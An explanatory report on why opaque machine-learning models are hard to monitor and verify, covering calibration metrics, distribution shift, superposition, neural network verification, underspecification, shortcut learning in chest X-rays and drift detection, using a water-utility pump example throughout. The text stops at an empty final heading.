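# Why opaque machine-learning models are hard to monitor, and how poor training data skews their calibration

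## What do "opaque", "monitored" and "calibrated" mean?

In machine learning, engineers fit a program's rules to data instead of writing them by hand. The result is a model, a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, which turns an input (an X-ray, a satellite reading, a sentence) into an output (a diagnosis, a rain forecast, the next word). Hospitals, weather services, carmakers and chatbot companies all use such models. Many have so many parameters that nobody can trace how an input leads to an output. They also return an answer for any input, even one unlike anything in their training data, and most attach a number to the answer that looks like a probability. The reliability of that number depends heavily on the training data, and the people who supervise the model often have little besides the number to go on.

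### From examples to a probability

An imaginary water utility wants to know which of its pumps will fail within 30 days. Its engineers collect past records of vibration, temperature and age, and label each record with whether the pump failed in the next 30 days. This outcome label is the true answer for that case. Training starts from random parameters. A program runs the records through the formula, compares the outputs with the labels, computes a penalty (the loss) and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps, often millions of times.

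The usual loss for one record is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If a pump fails and the model had put the probability of failure at 0.5, the loss is 0.69; if the model had put it at 0.01, the loss is 4.6. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the standard result that this loss, averaged over the whole population, reaches its minimum only when the model outputs the true probabilities. The result does not guarantee this for a finite set of records, because a large model that already classifies nearly all its training records correctly can lower the loss further just by raising its confidence.

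The last stage of the model produces one raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function with the name softmax turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

If the logits are 2.2 for "no failure" and 0 for "failure", their exponentials are about 9 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. A language model's last step is the same, with a logit for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The highest probability is the model's confidence in its answer. The probabilities of the possible answers always add up to one, so softmax can't assign any probability to "this input resembles nothing in the training data", and the output for a corrupted sensor reading looks like any other. Softmax also doesn't guarantee that predictions with a probability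 of 0.9 are right nine times in ten, which can only be checked by comparing them with outcomes.

### Opacity

*How the Machine 'Thinks'* (Jenna Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three reasons for calling a model opaque. A company or a state may keep the model secret. The people it affects may lack the technical skill to read it. Or the model may be hard to understand because of its scale and because its parameters, which are optimised over a great many examples, need not correspond to any steps of reasoning that a person would recognise.

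Publication would end the secrecy, and education would fix the lack of skill, but neither helps an expert who already has every file and still cannot say what the model will do with the next case. In this report, a model is opaque if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output well enough to predict or check its behaviour. Opacity in this sense is a matter of degree. Anyone can check the rule "overhaul the pump if vibration exceeds 7 mm per second", while a formula with four weights takes some practice. A network with ten million parameters is opaque even if the utility publishes them all.

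### Monitoring

Monitoring a model means measuring it repeatedly while it is in use to learn whether it still works as intended. Someone monitoring a model can look at four things.

- The inputs. Engineers can compare this month's vibration readings with those in the training records, and so catch a broken sensor or a batch of pumps from a new maker as soon as the readings arrive. The comparison does not reveal whether the model copes with them.
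- The outputs, with their confidence. If the share of pumps with a high score doubles in a month, something has changed. It may be the pumps or it may be the model, and the scores alone cannot separate the two.
- The internal activity, meaning the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. A probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from those numbers, may pick up a distinction that the output leaves out. This takes access to the model's insides, plus evidence that the probe reads what its makers suppose.
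- The outcome labels. Only these allow a direct count of how often the model is right. They also come last: the utility has to wait 30 days, and it never learns what would have happened to a pump that it overhauled in the meantime.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and frequency. For a yes-or-no event, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, give a condition that amounts to this:

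P(event | score = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

The vertical bar means "given that". The event should occur in a fraction p of all cases with a score of p. The condition involves only the score, so these cases can differ in other ways. For example, a group of pumps with a score of 0.1 may contain a few that are almost certain to fail and many that are almost certain to keep running. If one in ten fails, the score is calibrated.

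Calibration is therefore a property of groups of cases. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) shows that a single forecast of 0.7 misses by 0.3 if the event occurs and by 0.7 if it does not. A single forecast can match its outcome only if it is 0 or 1. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a note from the UK Met Office explaining that a dry day after an 80% forecast of rain does not make the forecast wrong, but that over many days with that forecast, it should rain on about 80% of them.

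When a model has more than two possible answers to choose from, "calibrated" can refer to several conditions, some stricter than others. The most common concerns only the top answer. Guo and colleagues expect 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 to be correct. The model is overconfident if fewer are correct and underconfident if more are. A stricter condition applies to the whole set of probabilities. Lane notes that the difference could matter for safety, because the right action may depend on an unlikely outcome with severe consequences. For example, a diagnostic model's top answers could be correct exactly as often as its confidence implies, while the probability it assigns to a rare tumour is far too low.

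People also use "calibrated" more loosely, for behaviour that is in proportion to the circumstances, as when a driver slows a little for drizzle and a lot for ice. A control system could have perfectly calibrated failure scores in the statistical sense and still respond out of proportion, for example by shutting down the whole plant whenever one pump's score reached 0.1. From here on, this report uses "calibrated" and "miscalibrated" only in the statistical sense, and "proportionate" for the looser one.

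### Measuring it: the pump example

Suppose the utility tests its model on 1,000 pumps whose outcomes it knows. The model gives 800 of them a score of 0.1, and 80 of those fail. It gives the other 200 a score of 0.7, and 100 of those fail. The score of 0.1 matches the 10% failure rate in the first group, but the score of 0.7 is too high because only 50% of the second group fail.

A reliability diagram plots this comparison, with the score on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the point (0.1, 0.1) lies on the diagonal, and the point (0.7, 0.5) falls below it because the score is too high. Real models seldom produce the same score twice, so analysts group similar scores into bins and plot each bin's average score against its observed frequency. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint an early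 example, a 1920 table in which the meteorologist Cleve Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, a rate of 53%, so his forecasts in that range were slightly too low.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between score and frequency, with each group weighted by its share of the cases:

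ECE = 0.8 × |0.1 − 0.1| + 0.2 × |0.5 − 0.7| = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

The scores are therefore off by four percentage points on average. For a real model, this figure also depends on how the analyst draws the bins. The largest gap in any bin, called the maximum calibration error, is 0.2.

Whether four points matter depends on the decision. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that a calibrated score justifies acting when it exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. If an unnecessary overhaul wastes €3,000 and a missed failure costs €2,000, the threshold is 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6. A score of 0.7 is above the threshold, so the utility overhauls all 200 high-scoring pumps and wastes €300,000 on the 100 sound ones. But the true frequency of failure is 0.5, which is below the threshold, and leaving all 200 alone would have cost €200,000.

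The Brier score can be calculated without bins. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state anything other than what they thought. In its modern yes-or-no form, it is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.1 adds 0.01 for a pump that keeps running and 0.81 for one that fails, and the average over the 1,000 pumps is 0.130. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors for both answers, so it runs from 0 to 2 and would give 0.26.) Exaggerating a forecast makes the average score worse. Where half the pumps fail, a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 on average and a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.29.

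In a decomposition that Lane describes, the Brier score equals reliability, which measures calibration, minus resolution plus uncertainty. For the pumps, this gives 0.008 − 0.0256 + 0.1476 = 0.130.

- Reliability is the calibration error in squared form, 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008.
- Uncertainty depends only on the pumps. Overall 18% of them fail, and a forecaster who gave 0.18 every time would score 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476.
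- Resolution is the credit for sorting the pumps into groups whose failure rates (10% and 50%) differ from the overall 18%.

A model can therefore earn a good Brier score through good sorting while its confidence remains off.

### Accuracy, discrimination and calibration

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions when the utility treats every score of 0.5 or more as a prediction of failure. Discrimination is how well the scores rank failing pumps above sound ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen failing pump scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. The table compares the pump model with three variants on the same 1,000 pumps.

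| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump model (0.1 or 0.7) | 82% | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.130 |
| 0.18 for every pump | 82% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.148 |
| 0.55 for every pump that fails, 0.45 for the rest | 100% | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.203 |
| Pump model with 0.5 in place of 0.7 | 82% | 0.72 | 0 | 0.122 |

The model that gives every pump 0.18 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because its forecasts don't help the maintenance crew decide where to go. It has the same accuracy as the pump model, because 82% of pumps do not fail. Lane makes the same point with a classifier that always predicts 50% on evenly split data. Brier warned in 1950 that a good match between forecast and frequency does not show how useful the forecasts are; useful forecasts are generally near 0 or 1.

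The variant with scores of 0.55 and 0.45 has the opposite fault. It ranks every pump correctly, but anyone who read its scores as probabilities would think the outcome for each pump was close to a coin toss, and its Brier score is worse than the constant forecast's. The last row shows the effect of recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's scores to match observed frequencies. The ranking and accuracy don't change, and the calibration error disappears, at least on these pumps.

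### Three kinds of shift

All these figures describe one set of pumps in one period. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can take three basic forms.

A shift in the inputs changes which cases the model sees, but a case with given readings is as likely to fail as before. For example, the utility might take over a neighbouring network full of old pumps. The model may still do badly on these pumps if its training data included few old ones. The extreme case is an out-of-distribution input, which is of a kind absent or nearly absent from the training data.

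In a prior shift, only the frequency of the outcome changes, so failing pumps look the same as before but there are more of them. Suppose the odds of failure double, which raises the overall rate from 18% to about 31%. Among pumps with a score of 0.1, the true odds go from 1:9 to 2:9, so the real chance of failure is now 0.18. The model still ranks the pumps as well as it did, but its scores are no longer calibrated. If the scores were calibrated before the shift and the new frequency is known, simple arithmetic can correct them. Silva Filho and colleagues describe a model trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives, then used where positives are four times as common as negatives. The threshold for a positive answer drops from 0.5 to 0.2.

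The last form is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, which many researchers call concept shift. For example, the utility fits a new type of bearing, and strong vibration, once a sign of trouble, becomes harmless. A prior shift also changes what a given reading implies, but it multiplies the odds by the same factor everywhere, so one correction works for all cases. A new bearing, however, may reverse the meaning of one reading without affecting the others. The readings and the model's scores can both look just as they did in training, in which case the utility can detect the change only from its outcome labels.

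## Why can't a model's behaviour be predicted from its parts or its test score?

Suppose a programmer at the water utility had written the pump rules by hand: overhaul a pump if its vibration exceeds 7 mm per second, or if it is over 15 years old and running hot. Each condition has its own line of code. A colleague can change the 7 to an 8 and know exactly which pumps the change affects, and a tester can check every branch of the program with made-up data for a few pumps.

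A trained network has no such line. Its treatment of vibration comes out of thousands of multiplications, and the same parameters also shape the score of every other pump, so changing one of them nudges a great many scores at once. The engineers can find out which scores moved only by running the model again. (Some models, such as short decision trees, do keep readable rules. The difficulty here is with networks.)

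### One unit, many features

A network consists of layers of units, or neurons. A typical unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This last step, max(0, x), is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit.

Engineers could read a network much as they read a program if each unit tracked a single "feature", meaning a property of the input that the network represents, such as a worn bearing or a blocked intake. Networks seldom work like this, partly because they have more features than units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that such a network cannot give each feature its own unit, so the features have to share units, which is called superposition.

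For example, a network with two units can store three features (a worn bearing, a blocked intake and a faulty sensor) as directions in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart. To read a feature back, the network measures how far the stored point lies along that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero.

| Faults present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Bearing reading | Intake reading | Sensor reading |
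|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Intake | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensor | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bearing and intake | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when only one fault occurs at a time, but neither unit can be interpreted by itself. Unit 1 responds to all three faults, and a value of −0.5 could indicate a blocked intake or a faulty sensor. If an engineer switched off unit 2 to see what it did, the network could no longer tell those two faults apart, but the bearing readings would stay the same.

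The last two rows show the errors that sharing causes. Two simultaneous faults each register at half strength, and three cancel out, so the pump in the worst condition looks sound. If each fault affects one pump in a hundred, independently of the others, about 3 pumps in 10,000 have two faults. A test on 1,000 pumps would probably include none of them, so the network would pass.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, showed that training can produce this arrangement without anyone designing it. They trained small ReLU networks on artificial data and varied how rarely each feature occurred. In one experiment, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when the features were common, but stored all five when they were rare enough. Elhage and colleagues also reported that units with one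 clear meaning seemed to be rare in the large language models they had examined.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a unit that responds to city names, date formats, fragments of program code or proper names, depending on context, and notes that this need not be a failure of training. Rare features are well suited to sharing a unit because they seldom occur together, while frequent or safety-critical features may need directions that overlap less with others. But the training loss is an average over records, so it favours frequent features, and a pump fault can be both rare and critical.

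Superposition may not be the only reason units respond to unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats it as a possible cause of some mixed units. Researchers have built tools to separate the features, but even with a complete list of them, we would not know which ones will be active together. If 5 out of 100 features are active at a time, there are about 75 million possible sets.

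### Proving a property of the whole network

A proof could show how a network behaves without anyone knowing what its parts mean. A program called a verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a required output. It tries to prove that the network gives the required output for every input in the range, or to find an input for which it doesn't. The range can contain infinitely many inputs, which no test could cover.

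Suppose a verifier must prove that a small network's output never exceeds 1.5. The network takes one input x between −1 and 1 and adds the outputs of two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Each unit can reach 1, so adding their maximums gives a bound of 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. The verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0, and if x is negative, the first unit does, so the sum is at most 1 in both cases. This proof needs only two cases, but every further unit that might be either on or off can double the number. With 300 units, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

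Better methods avoid most of these cases most of the time, but there is good reason not to expect a method that always avoids them. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, showed that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, and that the problem is at least as hard as any other problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. In the worst case, the running time of every known method for such problems grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger.

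The argument translates logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle might have hundreds of conditions of the form "A or B or not C", and solving it means finding out whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a unit that computes max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 when this example condition fails and 0 when it holds. The network has a unit like this for each condition, plus a few units that rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Its outputs can then sum to zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a method that could verify any network quickly could also solve any such puzzle quickly.

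*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) accepted the claim but found flaws in the original proof. One flaw was that the proof let a procedure guess a real number as a counterexample without limiting how many digits it takes to write down. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

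This result describes the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to check. Katz and colleagues also built a solver that extends the simplex method for linear inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver lets the input and output of a ReLU be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the mismatches as it goes, and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and five inputs, and was about ten times larger than anything existing methods could analyse at the time. The checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

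### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers have improved a lot since then, as the results of an annual competition show. The 2025 round had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 round ranked 13 tools on 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In the 2026 main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Like the other leading tools, it bounds each layer's outputs in the quick way and splits cases where the bound is too loose.

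The overall rate hides large differences between networks. These are the winner's results on six of the sets:

| Problem set | Network | Settled | Of which proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft turn advice (ACAS Xu) | 300 units, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Sentence filter for chatbots | about 4,000 parameters, 30 inputs | 1,080 of 1,080 | 418 |
| Photo classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 | 18 |
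| Small vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers | 123 of 200 | 123 |
| Image classifiers trained for robustness | 7-layer convolutional networks | 38 of 60 | 27 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 36 of 45 | 0 |

Three tools now solve every ACAS Xu problem within a limit of about two minutes per problem. The transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, remain hard even after their designers shrank them to two or three layers, with an accuracy of about 60%. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the designers had removed nearly every case with a known counterexample, and they warn that the set may therefore not expose false proofs. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

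The success with VGG-16 suggests that size is only part of the difficulty. Most of the image problems test only whether the classification of one photograph stays the same if every pixel changes by at most a small amount. For the transformers, that amount was 1/255 of the brightness range. A proof covers all the images within that limit and none outside it, and it doesn't establish that the original classification was right. Proofs about every possible state exist, but for systems with few inputs. One set in the 2026 competition covered controllers with two to six state variables and at most 4,000 parameters.

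A verifier also needs the requirement as a formula. "Never advise a left turn when the other aircraft is close on the left" translates into inequalities about distance and angle. But nobody can define what pneumonia looks like in terms of pixels, which is why the hospital needs a learned model to recognise it.

Verifying the sentence filter is far from verifying a chatbot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. Even for that classifier, 662 of the 1,080 problems ended in a counterexample, a point in the permitted region that the classifier gets wrong.

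Training can make networks easier to verify but less accurate. One network design in the robustness set, when trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 2/255, classified 84% of test images correctly and was proved robust on 66%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

Verifiers contain bugs like any other software. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample, and the winner did so once. Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network computes with a limited number of digits. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for tools to output proofs that other programs can check.

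### How much a clean test proves

Where proof is out of reach, there is testing. Suppose the utility defines a failure as a score below 0.1 for a pump that then breaks down within the 30 days, and finds no failure in n independent trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a clean run at least a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound:

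(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. A model that scores a million readings a day could pass this test and still fail 1,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, and a single failure among them raises it to about 1.6 in a million.

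The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand readings from one pump on one afternoon are so similar that they provide little more evidence than a single trial. The bound applies to the mixture of cases in the test. If 1% of the pumps come from a small manufacturer, a test of 3,000 contains about 30 of them, so the bound for those pumps is roughly one in ten.

In a hand-written program, a tester can use one input to represent all those that take the same branch, because they go through the same few steps. A network may treat even nearby or similar-looking inputs differently. The counterexamples in the verification contest, for instance, are very close to inputs the network handles correctly.

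The bound does not apply to inputs unlike those in the test. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a learned controller for racing drones that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions easily outflew it.

### Same score, different model

The utility also can't tell from the test score which of many possible models it has. Training starts from random parameters, which depend on a number called the seed. Runs with different seeds end with different parameters, but engineers usually treat the resulting models as interchangeable if they do equally well on held-out data. These are cases from the same source that the engineers kept out of training.

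D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good scores on held-out data. They looked for differences between such models using stress tests, which use inputs chosen to differ from the training data in a particular way.

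The first experiment trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photo collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies classified an average of 75.9% of the held-out photos correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photos, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on clean photos barely predicted its score on corrupted ones, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary test score would not have selected the most robust one.

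Despite their near-identical scores, two copies gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary photos, on average. On ObjectNet, a set of photos that show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, they disagreed on 51%.

BiT, a larger and more accurate model, showed the same pattern. Its 30 versions averaged 86.2% on clean photos, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 46.2% on photos with altered contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

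D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point of the last training stage. The training photographs came from four types of camera. The versions' AUROC varied more on photographs from a fifth type than on the standard test, and sampling error did not easily account for the difference (p = 0.007), although only 287 photographs came from that camera. They then plotted reliability diagrams, which show calibration, for two of the versions. The curves were nearly identical for each familiar camera and clearly different for the new one. A hospital that checked both versions on its old cameras would have had no grounds for choosing between them, but if it then bought the new type of camera, the probabilities it got would have depended on the random starting point of the version it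 chose.

For language, D'Amour and colleagues used BERT, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters. They trained it from scratch five times and adapted each result to new tasks 20 times, which gave 100 versions per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. All the versions did about equally well, with ratings that correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. D'Amour and colleagues then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The gap between the two ratings followed the actual share of women in each profession closely in some versions, with a correlation of 0.7, and only loosely in others, at 0.3. The strength of this correlation had little to do with accuracy on the task, so a version could do the task well without relying heavily on the stereotype.

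The seed did not matter in every test. The accuracy of the ResNet copies on ObjectNet varied by only 0.2 points, and when the researchers compared ten versions of a skin-disease model across skin types, chance could explain most of the variation. The models are also old, and practitioners now use much larger ones. But the cause of the effect is not specific to these models, because held-out data can only separate models that behave differently on it. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes one particular trained model and does not carry over to others of the same design. A utility that retrains its pump model every quarter therefore can't apply last quarter's 3,000 clean trials to the new model.

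### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In the cases above, a better model was available at the same score, and the seed determined whether training found it. Sometimes a flawed model scores higher. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they already suspected were cancerous. The ink was useful evidence in the training photographs, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse. Researchers use the term shortcut learning when a model relies on a cue that goes along with the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

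The best-known early case involved chest X-rays. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on about 158,000 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two sources. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

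The difference between the hospitals explains much of the drop. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai images from NIH images more than 99.9% of the time, and pneumonia rates differed greatly between the two. Ranking the held-out images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

To check that this was the cause, Zech and colleagues resampled the training images so that the two hospitals had either equal rates of pneumonia or a tenfold difference. The tenfold difference made the data worse for the purpose but raised the score on held-out images from the same hospitals. That gain did not carry over to Indiana.

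A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many developers took chest X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the collections could then serve as a sign of the disease. In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt such models and used post-hoc explanations to show that they relied on text markers at the edge of the film and on the image borders, as well as on the lungs. The models' AUROC fell from above 0.99 on held-out images to below 0.8 on images from other hospitals.

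Testing these models at another hospital would have revealed the problem, but DeGrave and colleagues caution that such testing isn't sufficient, because the new hospital may have the same quirk. If two hospitals both use a portable machine for their sickest patients, a model that recognises the machine will do well at both. The problem has persisted since these early studies, and in 2025 the National Academies still listed it among the main sources of error in clinical use. They noted that systems for pneumonia and retinal disease perform poorly on data from other hospitals or devices, and that models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on others.

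## Why is it hard to tell that a deployed model has started to fail?

Ordinary software often leaves a trace when it breaks. A program that can't find a file stops, and its operator gets an error message. A failing model, by contrast, still turns every input into a score, and the operator can't tell just by looking at a score whether it is wrong.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that uses a model to predict which subscribers are about to leave. One of the model's inputs is how much each person has listened lately, which another program calculates by matching subscribers to their listening records. If the identifiers stop matching, that program fills in a zero. The model then receives the same value for a devoted listener as for someone who has lost interest, and it gives both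 a high chance of leaving. The failure is hard to notice because nothing has crashed and zero is a normal value for this input.

The surest way to notice the failure would be to compare the model's predictions with what the subscribers later did. That requires outcome labels, which are hard to get for a model in use.

### Late, costly and altered labels

Each label for the streaming model arrives 37 days after the prediction, because the model scores a subscription seven days before it expires and the service then waits 30 days for a renewal before counting the subscriber as lost. Leest and colleagues note that a fraud may be discovered only through a customer's report or a later chargeback, and that a loan default takes months. Some labels don't arrive unless someone pays for them. For example, a hospital may need specialists to reread X-rays to find out whether a model is right.

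*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, describes the same trouble among practitioners in many fields. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report's most basic category of monitoring is checking whether a system still works as intended, and practitioners described three main barriers to it. They lacked good sets of true answers to compare outputs with. They struggled to detect drift, meaning a distribution shift that develops during use, and the loss of performance that may come with it. Some problems also emerge only over long periods, so detecting them takes extra logging and a long wait.

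Rao and colleagues also heard that teams often have no agreed baseline and no threshold for how far performance may fall before someone has to act. One participant was unsure what the plan was after monitoring detected an anomaly. The report focuses on generative systems such as chatbots, whose answers often can't be checked against a reliable reference. It gathers opinions and published remarks, so it doesn't measure how common each problem is.

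Even a label that arrives promptly can mislead, because people act on predictions. Suppose the water utility's model flags 100 pumps in a month, and 90 of them would fail without maintenance. The crew overhauls all 100, which prevents nine failures in ten, so only 9 pumps fail. The records make the model look wrong about 91 pumps, although it was right about 90. A year later, a new type of bearing has made strong vibration harmless, and only 30 of the 100 flagged pumps would fail without maintenance. The crew overhauls them all, and 3 fail. The model has become far worse, but the utility's records show only a fall from 9 failures to 3, which is small enough to be chance.

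The utility still gets accurate labels for the pumps that the model did not flag, so it can count the failures the model missed. It could also leave a few randomly chosen flagged pumps alone and see whether they fail. A hospital can't do that with patients it believes to be in danger. It can log a new model's scores without showing them to anyone, but this only helps until the alerts go live. A bank that turns down an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Retraining on the utility's altered records can make matters worse, because the next model will learn that pumps with strong vibration rarely fail.

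### Same logs, different accuracy

Without labels, the utility has only its logs, which contain readings and scores. The 100 flagged pumps can have the same readings and the same scores whether 90 of them are going to fail or 30. The reason is clear from the formula for the accuracy of a model f:

accuracy = Σₓ P(x) × P(y = f(x) | x)

Here x is an input, y is the true answer, and the sum runs over all inputs. The logs show how common each input is, P(x), and what the model answers, f(x), but not how often that answer is correct for that input. The training labels supplied that frequency, but it may have changed since training. If it could have changed in any way, the same logs are consistent with any accuracy from 0 to 100%.

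*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), by Saurabh Garg and colleagues, proves that working out accuracy from unlabelled data is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible model for those data. Anyone who could work out the accuracy of every model could keep the best one, and would then have learned the task without any new labels. Any method that estimates accuracy without labels must therefore make some assumption, stated or not, about how the data have changed since training.

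Leest and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption is wrong, using two existing methods and a model that predicts whether subscribers will leave the streaming service.

- Reweighting takes old cases with known outcomes and gives more weight to those that resemble the current ones. It assumes that people with the same recorded activity are as likely to leave as before.
- Optimal transport pairs each current case with old ones and borrows their outcomes. It assumes that the recorded values have changed but the people behind them have not.

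They then raised the share of inactive users, set the recorded activity of a random half of users to zero, as a failed match would, or did both. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects both false alarms and misses.

| What changed | Assume no change in performance | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inactive users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
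| Failed match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well on the change it was built for, but on the other change it did worse than no method at all. When both changes happened together, assuming that performance had stayed the same gave the best estimate.

### Drift tests

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 academic papers and industry articles in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. They explain that engineers use drift as a stand-in for performance because true answers are often unavailable while a model is running.

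The standard tool is a two-sample test. It takes a batch of recent inputs and a batch from training, measures how much they differ, and calculates how likely a difference at least that large would be if both batches came from the same source. If the probability is below a chosen limit, such as 5%, the test raises an alarm. (Other detectors check one input at a time for unfamiliarity.)

Some alarms happen by chance. A utility that tests each of 40 sensor readings separately every day, at a 5% significance level, should expect two false alarms a day even if nothing has changed. It can choose a stricter level to get fewer false alarms, but then it will miss more real changes.

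Large samples cause a different kind of unwanted alarm. Suppose the average vibration rises from 5.00 to 5.02 mm per second, with a standard deviation of 1. A test comparing two samples of 100 readings could not reliably detect this rise. With two samples of 100,000, the standard error of the difference is √(1/100,000 + 1/100,000), or about 0.0045. The rise is then about 4.5 standard errors, which would happen by chance about once in 100,000 comparisons. The change is real, but it will barely affect the model's scores.

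Large changes can be harmless too. Leest and colleagues point out that drift measures correlate only weakly with losses in performance. They put five faults into twelve weeks of data and followed the streaming model through it. In week 6, the link to the table of user profiles failed for a substantial share of subscribers, but repairing it would have improved the predictions very little, and a fault in the payment data mattered more.

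Drift tests assume that the inputs change whenever the model gets worse, and that any change in the inputs matters. The first assumption fails with the new bearing, because the readings can stay the same while their meaning changes.

### Confidence and disagreement

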